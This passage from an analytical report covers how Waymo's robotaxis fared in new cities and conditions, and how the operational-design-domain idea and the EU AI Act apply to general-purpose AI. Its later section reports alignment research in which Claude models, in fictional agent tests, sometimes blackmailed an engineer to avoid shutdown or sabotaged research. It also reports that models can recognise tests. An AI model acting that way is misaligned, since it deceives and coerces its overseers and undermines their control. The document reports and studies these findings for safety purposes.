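This argument is partly convincing. Falling snow affects lidar, and slush affects tyres, in much the same way in both cities. But test drives in Minneapolis can't show which Denver streets the ploughs reach last, where meltwater refreezes overnight, or how local drivers behave on ice.

In July 2026, ten months after Waymo arrived in Denver, driverless rides there were still weeks away (Metzger, *No-mo drivers*, 2026). Public service began in September, on the same day as in San Diego and Tampa (Fox Business, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). The service covers 60 square miles of Denver (CBS News, *Waymo begins offering rides in Denver*). In late November, Waymo was still testing its cars in snow (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms*, 2026).

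Opening in Denver in September let Waymo start in a narrow domain and gain local experience before winter. That is a sensible way to expand if the cars stay off the road in any snow they aren't ready for. It also means Denver's first crash results will provide little evidence about driving in winter.

### The crash record

The largest analysis comes from Waymo itself and covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. It compares the crashes that Waymo must report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same counties. To make the comparison fairer, Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figures to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. The resulting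 rate for Waymo is 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% lower than the human rate of 3.77.

The adjustment for unreported crashes raises the human rate by nearly half. Without it, Waymo would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes. Waymo doesn't adjust the rate for crashes in which an airbag opened, and the difference there is also 82%.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, has studied an earlier and smaller record. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of reported crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They found 64 crashes that met this test in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). This was 68% fewer per mile than human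 drivers had. The reduction for injury crashes alone was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

The results by city are less consistent:

| City | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers' injury crashes per million miles | Difference in injury crashes (Waymo) | Difference in police-reportable crashes (IIHS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% | −76% |
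| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% | −71% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% | +4% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% | Not studied |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | −68% |

San Francisco is Waymo's best city in the company's own analysis but one of its two worst in the IIHS study. The two studies cover different periods and kinds of crash, and they calculate the human crash rate differently, so the figures don't necessarily conflict. But a buyer or regulator who saw only one study would get a very different impression of how well the system works there from someone who saw only the other.

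### Do new cities resemble old ones?

The percentages are a poor guide to transfer because they depend on how often human drivers crash in each city. The human rate in San Francisco is more than three times the rate in Phoenix, while Waymo's own rate varies only from 0.52 to 0.86. Waymo's own rate is more useful, although it also depends on how difficult the streets are and how other people drive.

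By this measure, the two newest cities in the table resemble the older ones. Austin has the lowest rate, and Atlanta's is slightly below that of Los Angeles. Atlanta's rate comes from only about seven crashes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.7 per million miles. Even the top of that range is about a quarter of the human rate.

Waymo has not yet driven enough miles in Atlanta to show whether it has fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. It lists 100% fewer there because it has had none. But human drivers would have had only about 1.9 such crashes over the same distance, and at that rate there is a 15% chance of having none. Waymo would need about 14 million miles in Atlanta without a serious injury to show at 95% confidence that its rate is below the human one.

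Early results can also make a service look less safe than it is. Waymo began limited operation in Austin in 2024 and the IIHS data stop at the end of that year, so the 4% increase comes from a small sample. Waymo's analysis of 21 million miles in Austin shows 84% fewer injury crashes. The two analyses use different measures, so this doesn't prove that the system improved, but it does show that a city's first few months of data are weak evidence.

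### What the average hides

San Francisco accounts for 30% of the miles in Waymo's analysis but 54% of the injury crashes that human drivers would have had over the same distance, so it has a large influence on the overall figure. The reduction in injury crashes is 82% across all five cities but about 73% without San Francisco.

A pooled average can also hide a bad result in a new city. Suppose Waymo's cars drove 2 million miles in a sixth city and had 15 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had 7.5. Their injury crash rate there would be twice the human rate, but the overall reduction would fall only from 82% to 81%.

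The average excludes Waymo's newest cities, since the miles for the five cities add up to the published total. Atlanta first appeared in June 2026, in Waymo's *From the road* (2026). When the Denver service opened, Waymo described its cars as five times safer than human drivers, according to CBS News. That roughly matches the 82% reduction, which comes from cities with little or no snow. Teoh and colleagues limit their conclusion to "reasonably similar deployment areas", according to AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas*.

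The comparison has other limits that matter for a change of domain. It excludes freeways, and it doesn't count cases where a car drives into a closed lane or a flooded street without hitting anyone. The human figures also include crashes on days when storms kept Waymo's cars off the road, which makes the cars look slightly better than they would if they drove in all weather.

### Floods

When a driverless car gets into trouble, it may be outside its ODD, where it shouldn't have been driving, or inside it, where it should have coped. The first problem calls for better monitoring, and the second for a better system or a narrower ODD. Waymo has had both problems with floods.

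San Antonio has no regular snow. Waymo opened there in February 2026, about three months after it announced driverless tests. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026) reports that two empty cars entered floodwater in April, and that the water swept one of them into a creek.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), that car detected water it might be unable to cross, on a road with a 40 mph limit. It slowed down but kept going. The conditions were inside the ODD at that point, and the system recognised the hazard but responded badly, so better detection alone would not have saved the car.

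The same day, Waymo narrowed what it calls the "approved scope of operation" for all 3,791 affected vehicles. It used weather controls and map changes to exclude more of the times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. This removed from the ODD a condition that the cars handled badly, while the company worked on a final remedy.

That protects people only if the operator learns of a coming flood in time, and the official warning in Atlanta in May came too late. Waymo then suspended service in all its Texas cities as well, according to FOX 4's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in Dallas*.

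The next serious flooding was in San Francisco, where Waymo has served the public since 2022. On 18 November 2026, central San Francisco had 2.31 inches of rain, the most for that date since 1918 and nearly as much as in a normal November. At least five cars got stuck, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). One passenger's car stayed in a flooded junction for half an hour before remote staff moved it. Waymo paused the service at about 11 a.m., when some cars were already blocking traffic. Years of driving on the same streets had not prepared the system for this much water, so a company can face a new domain in a city it already serves.

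Waymo stopped its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on 23 November, before the next storm arrived. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) gives Waymo's reasons as severe rain forecasts, exceptionally high tides and official advice to avoid travel. Operators should suspend service in this way when conditions are forecast to fall outside the ODD. Riders temporarily lose the service, but no car has to find a safe place to stop in rising water.

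Too much caution also causes problems. In early May, a Waymo car in Austin blocked a lane in front of water that human drivers crossed without trouble, according to witnesses in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*. In Denver, the week before the service opened, a Waymo van stopped and another vehicle hit it from behind. Waymo told CBS News that the van had detected a pedestrian, but witnesses said they saw nobody crossing. If the witnesses were right, the van stopped for a false alarm, and an overcautious monitor is dangerous because it can cause such stops.

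### Freeway construction zones

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025, in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. At the launch, one of its engineering directors noted that collisions are more severe at freeway speeds, and that roadworks and police activity can also be different there, according to Baron, in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. So the company knew about the conditions that later caused trouble. They were inside the ODD, and the system handled them badly:

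| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents, cars pass ramp closure signs and enter roadworks in Phoenix |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area |
| 25 June | Waymo starts to resume freeway driving with new software |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more cars enter closed lanes |
| 6 November | Waymo narrows the scope of operation |
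| 9 November | Three more cars enter closed lanes |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from freeways |

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the events up to June. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an article about the recall documents from the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, covers the later incidents. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents in October and November.

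Waymo's first correction after the April incidents was mainly to restrict freeway driving until it had improved how its cars received and responded to information about closures. In May, cars failed in a different way in another region. Waymo found that the system had either failed to recognise a construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. It recalled 3,871 vehicles and installed software that recognised construction zones better and slowed the cars near them.

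The autumn incidents show that this correction did not generalise well enough. Thirteen incidents cover only a small share of the ways workers can arrange cones, signs and lorries. The incident counts, 13 before the correction and 11 after, don't show whether the software improved, because Waymo hasn't published how many closures its cars passed correctly in each period.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles concluded that Waymo's freeway driving posed an "imminent hazard to public safety". Kelety's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that the department's order also followed an incident on 6 November, in which a Waymo car tried to get past police vehicles that were holding back traffic. The order covered only California, but Waymo also suspended freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving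 cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* says that Waymo filed a new recall over closed freeway lanes on 19 November and was still developing a remedy.

### One fault in thousands of cars

Waymo's cars share software, so they also share its faults. This is probably why seven of them entered closed lanes on one day in May. It is also why the flood recall covered the whole driverless fleet, although the car that prompted it was in San Antonio.

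School buses are another example. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped, or began to stop, and then drove on before the bus had switched off its flashing lights or withdrawn its stop arm. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that a car passed a stopped bus in Atlanta and that the Austin school district listed 19 violations in its city. School buses are an ordinary part of city traffic, so it would be unreasonable to treat them as outside the ODD.

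Waymo updated the software in November 2025, but the district reported at least five violations after the company said it had fixed the problem. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed. The inquiry covers nearly 3,000 vehicles, and most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the remedy.

A fault can also depend on a brief combination of events that few tests would include. In May 2026, a Waymo car correctly stopped for a police officer directing traffic by hand. Passing vehicles then hid the officer from view. When they had gone by, the car drove off without permission and hit another vehicle. The system had recognised the signal but didn't retain it for long enough. Waymo completed a correction on 6 November, and its recall for the fault covers 4,488 vehicles.

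Corrections also reach every city quickly. Waymo installed its freeway update in all its driverless cars in two weeks. But so far neither the school bus update nor the freeway update has ended the incidents.

### How California and Texas approve driverless cars

To run driverless cars in California, a company must specify their ODD in its permit application, including the conditions it excludes, and certify that the cars can't drive themselves outside it. The company needs further approval to extend the domain. In November 2025, the DMV enlarged Waymo's permit area to the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025). Waymo still needed approval from a second regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, to carry passengers in San Diego.

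The DMV can also take away part of a domain. Rules adopted in April 2026 let it impose targeted restrictions on a fleet, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). It could therefore bar a fleet from freeways while still allowing it on city streets.

Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations before it can resume driverless freeway trips, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The published conditions don't include a maximum failure rate. If the DMV wanted 95% confidence that a car enters fewer than 1 closure in 1,000, Waymo's cars would need to encounter about 3,000 separate closures without entering any. Several cars passing the same cones on one night would count as little more than one encounter. Waymo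 can collect this evidence with specialists at the wheel, which the order still allows.

A Texas law passed in 2025 requires companies to get state authorisation to run driverless vehicles commercially, but the state doesn't approve individual cities, road types or weather conditions beforehand. To be authorised, a company certifies that its vehicles can obey traffic law, record data and reach a safe state if the system fails, and it gives emergency services a plan for dealing with them. The state can restrict or withdraw the authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public. Texas cities can't set their own rules for driverless cars, so the Austin school district could film and report violations, but the city could not ban the cars from streets around schools.

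Approving the domain in advance did not prevent the failures in California, where Waymo's cars had permission to use freeways. The advantage of California's system is that the company's declared domain is public and the regulator can remove the part that went wrong. In Texas, Waymo itself decided to stop when floods hit in May. Federal recalls apply in both states, but they address defects that have already been found, not whether a system is ready for a new city.

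### Local preparation or one system for everywhere

Waymo and Zoox prepare for each city with detailed maps, and their cars combine cameras, radar and lidar. The maps give the expected locations of lanes, kerbs and traffic lights, so the system doesn't have to work everything out from live sensor data. Each type of sensor can compensate for weaknesses in the others. The disadvantage is the cost of the sensors and of preparing and maintaining maps for every new city.

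Tesla and the London company Wayve want to avoid most of this local work. Tesla relies on cameras and trains its system on recordings from its customers' cars. Wayve trains a neural network to drive without detailed maps and offers the system to carmakers. Both companies argue that a system with enough varied experience will learn skills that carry over to new places, just as a person who learned to drive in one city can drive in another. Experiments with recorded driving give this argument some support: models trained in several cities did better in an unfamiliar city than models trained in only one. The companies can also argue that maps help least where a street has changed, such as at roadworks.

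Waymo's record supports part of each argument. Its maps didn't keep its cars out of construction zones, so local preparation can't replace a system that can interpret unfamiliar scenes. But Waymo also relied partly on maps to exclude flood-prone roads on the day of the San Antonio accident. Even a company that wants its cars to drive anywhere still needs some way to restrict the roads they use.

The strategies differ less than the companies' descriptions suggest. Waymo also describes its system as generalisable, and Tesla has opened its taxi service city by city. California Insider's *Waymo Launches First US Freeway Robotaxi Rides in California and Arizona* reports that in late 2025 Tesla's service in Austin was open only to invited riders and had a human safety operator in the car. Tesla has since launched the Cybercab, a purpose-built taxi, in Austin. The Los Angeles Times' *California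 DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an investigation into the Cybercab a day later, though an investigation is not a finding that the car is unsafe.

In 2025, Wayve reported that its system, developed mainly in Britain, had reached a similar level of performance in the United States with about 500 hours of American driving data. It also set out to drive in 500 cities with a safety driver on board. Each city separately tests whether the system transfers. However, these drives don't show how safe the system would be alone, because the safety driver prevents many mistakes from becoming crashes.

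A company that does less local preparation for a new city still needs the same amount of local evidence. A fleet of 100 taxis, each driving 150 miles a day, would take about two and a half years to cover the 14 million miles needed in a city like Atlanta. The company could shorten this by arguing that its results from earlier cities apply to the new one, but those results would have to be good.

So far, only Waymo has published enough to make that argument. The IIHS counted ten police-reportable crashes involving Zoox vehicles between 2021 and 2024 but couldn't calculate a rate, because companies must report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo published its driverless mileage voluntarily. Waymo's lead in published evidence therefore doesn't prove that its strategy is safer than its rivals'. Testing that would require each company's driverless mileage and injury crashes, listed separately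 for every city.

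## General-purpose models, which have no declared domain

A taxi company decides where its driverless cars may drive, so it can declare a domain, and a regulator can restrict it. A company that sells a language model, or a multimodal model that also handles images or sound, has much less control over how the model is used. One customer may use it to draft contracts and another to answer patients' questions, and many uses don't exist yet when the developer trains it. The developer therefore can't list the conditions of use, let alone state how often each will occur.

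A model's developer and the firm that builds a product on the model each have only part of the information that a safety case needs. The firm knows the conditions in which the product will be used but often can't find out how the developer made the model. It usually accesses the model over the internet and may not know what the training data contained. EASA lets the buyer of a ready-made model rely partly on the seller's documents, but that is little help if the seller doesn't provide them.

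### An ODD for each use

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposes declaring a domain for each use of a model instead of for the model itself. Khlaaf starts from aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, not a generic vehicle for every purpose. A general model has too many applications to assess together, so Khlaaf proposes a separate risk assessment for each intended use, based on an ODD with five attributes.

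Suppose a software company uses a bought-in model to build a documentation assistant, which listens to hospital consultations and drafts the notes. A short ODD might look like this (the entries are invented):

| Attribute | What it covers | Entry for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The field and the intended use | Drafting notes of adult outpatient consultations. No diagnosis, treatment advice or triage |
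| Users and agents | Everyone who uses, checks or supplies data to the system, or is its subject | Trained doctors, who correct and sign every note, and their patients |
| Vector | The parts through which harm can arise, from training data to interface | One microphone per room. Output goes only to a draft field in the patient's record |
| Protected characteristics | Groups that the system might treat worse | Patients of any background who speak English, including those with speech impairments |
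| Assets | Things the organisation has to protect | Patient records, staff time, the hospital's computers |

Khlaaf's list partly describes a domain and partly serves as a checklist for finding hazards. Its entries for application and users set checkable limits, but its entry for assets doesn't, because patient records are something to protect rather than a condition under which the assistant works. To test the assistant, engineers would still have to add ranges and frequencies, such as how noisy the rooms are and how many consultations involve an interpreter.

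Assessors work through combinations of the list's entries. In one of Khlaaf's examples, which combines health, training data and race, a skin cancer classifier may miss cancers in patients with darker skin if its training data represent those patients poorly. For the documentation assistant, assessors could combine language with training data and identify the risk that it mishears a patient with a strong accent and writes down the wrong drug.

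The assessors then rate how severe and how likely each hazard is, add safeguards and rate the hazard again. Khlaaf leaves open how to estimate the likelihood, since a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. The method can help a hospital decide what to test, but the hospital has to run the tests to find the failure rates.

### Can a language task have boundaries?

A rain gauge can show that the shuttle is close to its limit, but no instrument does this for a conversation. A consultation may start with a sore knee and end with the patient mentioning thoughts of suicide, and no simple rule determines which sentence took it outside the domain. A user can also change the model's task in a few words, which a shuttle passenger cannot do. If a doctor types "What dose should I give?", the model will probably answer, although the company tested it only for drafting notes.

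*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) applies the concept of an operational design domain (ODD) to AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Its ODD covers the use case, data, operational scope, customers, jurisdiction and consequences of failure. The paper identifies 52 candidate use cases in finance and describes the list as preliminary. It also calls for an agent to recognise when a request is outside its assessed domain, and then to halt, refuse or refer it to a person. That would be useful, but if this ability is learned, it may fail on the unfamiliar requests for which the agent needs it.

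Engineers can set firmer limits on what the system can do. They can give the documentation assistant a record button but no text box, leave it unconnected to the prescription system, and run it only on the accounts of doctors in the outpatient clinic. Because these limits are ordinary software, engineers can bound a language system's users and actions fairly precisely, but they can't bound what patients say, so they have to test the system on a sample of it.

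Sampling is feasible for a single use. If the hospital wants 95% confidence that fewer than 1 note in 1,000 contains a dangerous error, it needs to check the notes from about 3,000 independent consultations and find no such error. At ten minutes per note, this takes 500 hours. But the result covers only the version tested. If the supplier replaces the model every three months, the checking takes 2,000 hours a year, which is more than a full-time job. The hospital should insist on a contract that fixes the version for a stated period.

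### Ability can transfer without safe behaviour

A pedestrian detector is safe if it is good enough at its task, but a language model can be very good at a task and still do it in a harmful way, for example by hiding a mistake or exceeding its permissions. Developers create most of a model's abilities by training it on an enormous amount of text. They then use far fewer examples to teach it acceptable behaviour, in a step called *alignment training*. In a new domain, the model may keep its abilities but not its acceptable behaviour, which is more dangerous than losing both.

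*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that this happened with Anthropic's Claude 4 models. Nearly all of their relevant safety training consisted of chats with a user. But the models could also work as agents, using software tools by themselves, and in fictional tests of them as agents, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

Kutasov and colleagues mainly blame gaps in the safety training. They think that where the training gave no guidance, the model fell back on what it had learned earlier about how AIs behave, much of it probably from science fiction. In line with this, Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the test scenario had a different name.

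They then retrained Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime:

| Further training | Amount of text (million tokens, or word pieces) | Average misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Cases like the tests, in which the AI behaves well | 30 | 15% |
| Similar cases, in which the AI also gives ethical reasons | About 30 | About 3% |
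| More cases with reasons | About 85 | About 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 | About 1% or less |

In the advice examples, a person has the dilemma and the model only talks about it, while in the tests the model has to act. Even so, the examples worked as well as 28 times as much text about cases like the tests. This result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. Misbehaviour was 19% when the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles.

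Training a model on cases like the tests improved its test scores but not its results in separate automated audits, which look for misbehaviour in a wider range of situations. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such cases. The model's blackmail rate was close to zero, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Its test score had become a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere, as happens when a detector is trained on its own test images.

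Variety also helped, as it did for driving models trained in several cities. The researchers added descriptions of software tools and more varied instructions to ordinary chat examples. The model never needed the tools, but its behaviour in the agent tests improved faster.

These results show that safe behaviour can transfer to a very different situation, but they don't show how far it transfers. Three scenarios are a small sample, however often the researchers run each one. Even if they were a random sample of all the situations in which an agent might misbehave, passing all three would show only, with 95% confidence, that the model fails in at most about 63% of them. The broader audits add evidence, but Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behaviour that their evaluations don't detect.

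Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is less optimistic. Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which studies what happens inside models, judges that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the experiments, which include one method that generalised and one that didn't. The team's view is a judgement about the company's experience, not a measured rate, but it is a good reason not to treat the advice result as typical.

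There is also evidence that alignment training can generalise. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods against ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. But all ten problems already had public tests to train against, and a hospital may encounter a problem that nobody has described yet.

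A buyer can't predict how a general-purpose model will behave from its alignment training alone. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that received identical alignment training but ended up with different values, because they had earlier been trained on different documents about how they should behave. A hospital that knew every example in the alignment training would still have to test how the model behaves in its own clinic.

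### Who is responsible under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides duties according to the declared use. A *provider* develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name, and a *deployer* uses it. The Act defines a system's *intended purpose* as the use its provider intends, including "the specific context and conditions of use". An intended purpose is close to an ODD, although the definition doesn't require ranges or frequencies.

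The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. These include a list of sensitive uses, as well as AI in certain regulated products such as medical devices. Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- substantially modifies such a system, and it remains high-risk
- changes the intended purpose of another system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

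If the hospital starts using its documentation assistant to decide which emergency patients to see first, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system, because emergency triage is on the list of high-risk uses. It then has to manage the system's risks, document the system and have its conformity assessed. A *substantial modification* is a change that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Retraining a triage system on local records could count as one, unless the provider had planned and assessed the retraining in advance.

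A hospital in this position needs information that only the original provider has. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists the Act as in force and amended in July 2026. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), specifies that the original provider must supply technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. It also allows fines for providers that fail to do so.

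But the original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. A developer can therefore avoid the duty with a sentence in its terms of use. The hospital would still become the provider, but without any right to the documents it needs. A company that openly builds a triage product on a supplier's model is better placed. A separate rule requires the two to have a written agreement on information and technical access, and that rule doesn't have the same exception.

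None of these duties applies yet, because the amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. National authorities received their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026), but they can't enforce high-risk duties before those dates.

Older systems may be exempt for longer. A provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. (Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030.) A change in where the system is used doesn't by itself end the exemption. A triage system first sold to a city hospital in 2027 could be sold unchanged in 2029 to a rural one, where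 the patients are older and fewer staff can check its output, even though its failure rate might be much higher there.

### Declared uses or all foreseeable uses?

Khlaaf's approach would allow a general model only in uses that someone has declared and assessed. This would keep the amount of evidence manageable. The hospital needs 3,000 consultations for one kind of note, whereas testing all 52 financial use cases to the same standard in each of the 27 EU countries would take about 4.2 million trials. The approach also makes clear who has to produce the evidence. But every new use would need its own assessment, which removes part of the saving that makes a general model attractive and may keep small firms out.

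The approach is weakest where nobody enforces the declared limits. People will ask a general chatbot about their chest pain even if its terms of use exclude medical questions. Some faults also don't depend on how the model is used. A model that conceals its mistakes may do so in a bank as well as in a hospital, and thousands of products may be built on that model, so the fault may appear in all of them.

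The alternative is to require the developer to show that the model behaves safely in every use the developer can reasonably foresee. Only the developer can change the original training, and often only the developer can look inside the model. Being able to look inside is becoming more important. Lindsey reports growing concern that people will miss problems if they rely on a model's outputs and written reasoning, because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. A hospital that receives only the model's text can't examine that unwritten reasoning.

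But nobody could meet the requirement if it were taken literally. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* states that developers can't put a model in every environment, so they have to rely on tests in more limited settings. Models can also recognise some tests. In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings *more* often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even though they gave the wrong failure rates. A claim of "95% confidence across all foreseeable uses" also has no clear meaning without a defined population of uses to sample from.

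The better solution is for each company to provide the evidence it can collect. The deploying company should show that the model performs well enough in a declared use, since only that company can sample the real conditions. The developer should test for behaviour that would be harmful in almost any use, such as deception or exceeding permissions, including in situations unlike those in training. This wouldn't guarantee safety in an untested use, but neither company could use the other's ignorance as an excuse.

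A declared exclusion should reduce the developer's duties only if the developer also takes reasonable steps to enforce it. The July amendment already applies a similar test to one harm. Since 2 December 2026, companies may not sell a system in the EU that can foreseeably and reproducibly generate intimate images of real people without their consent, unless it has reasonable and adequate safeguards. The ban applies even if the provider never intended that use. Lawmakers could apply the same test to high-risk uses, so that a developer whose chatbot readily performs emergency triage could not avoid its duties just by forbidding triage in the terms of use.
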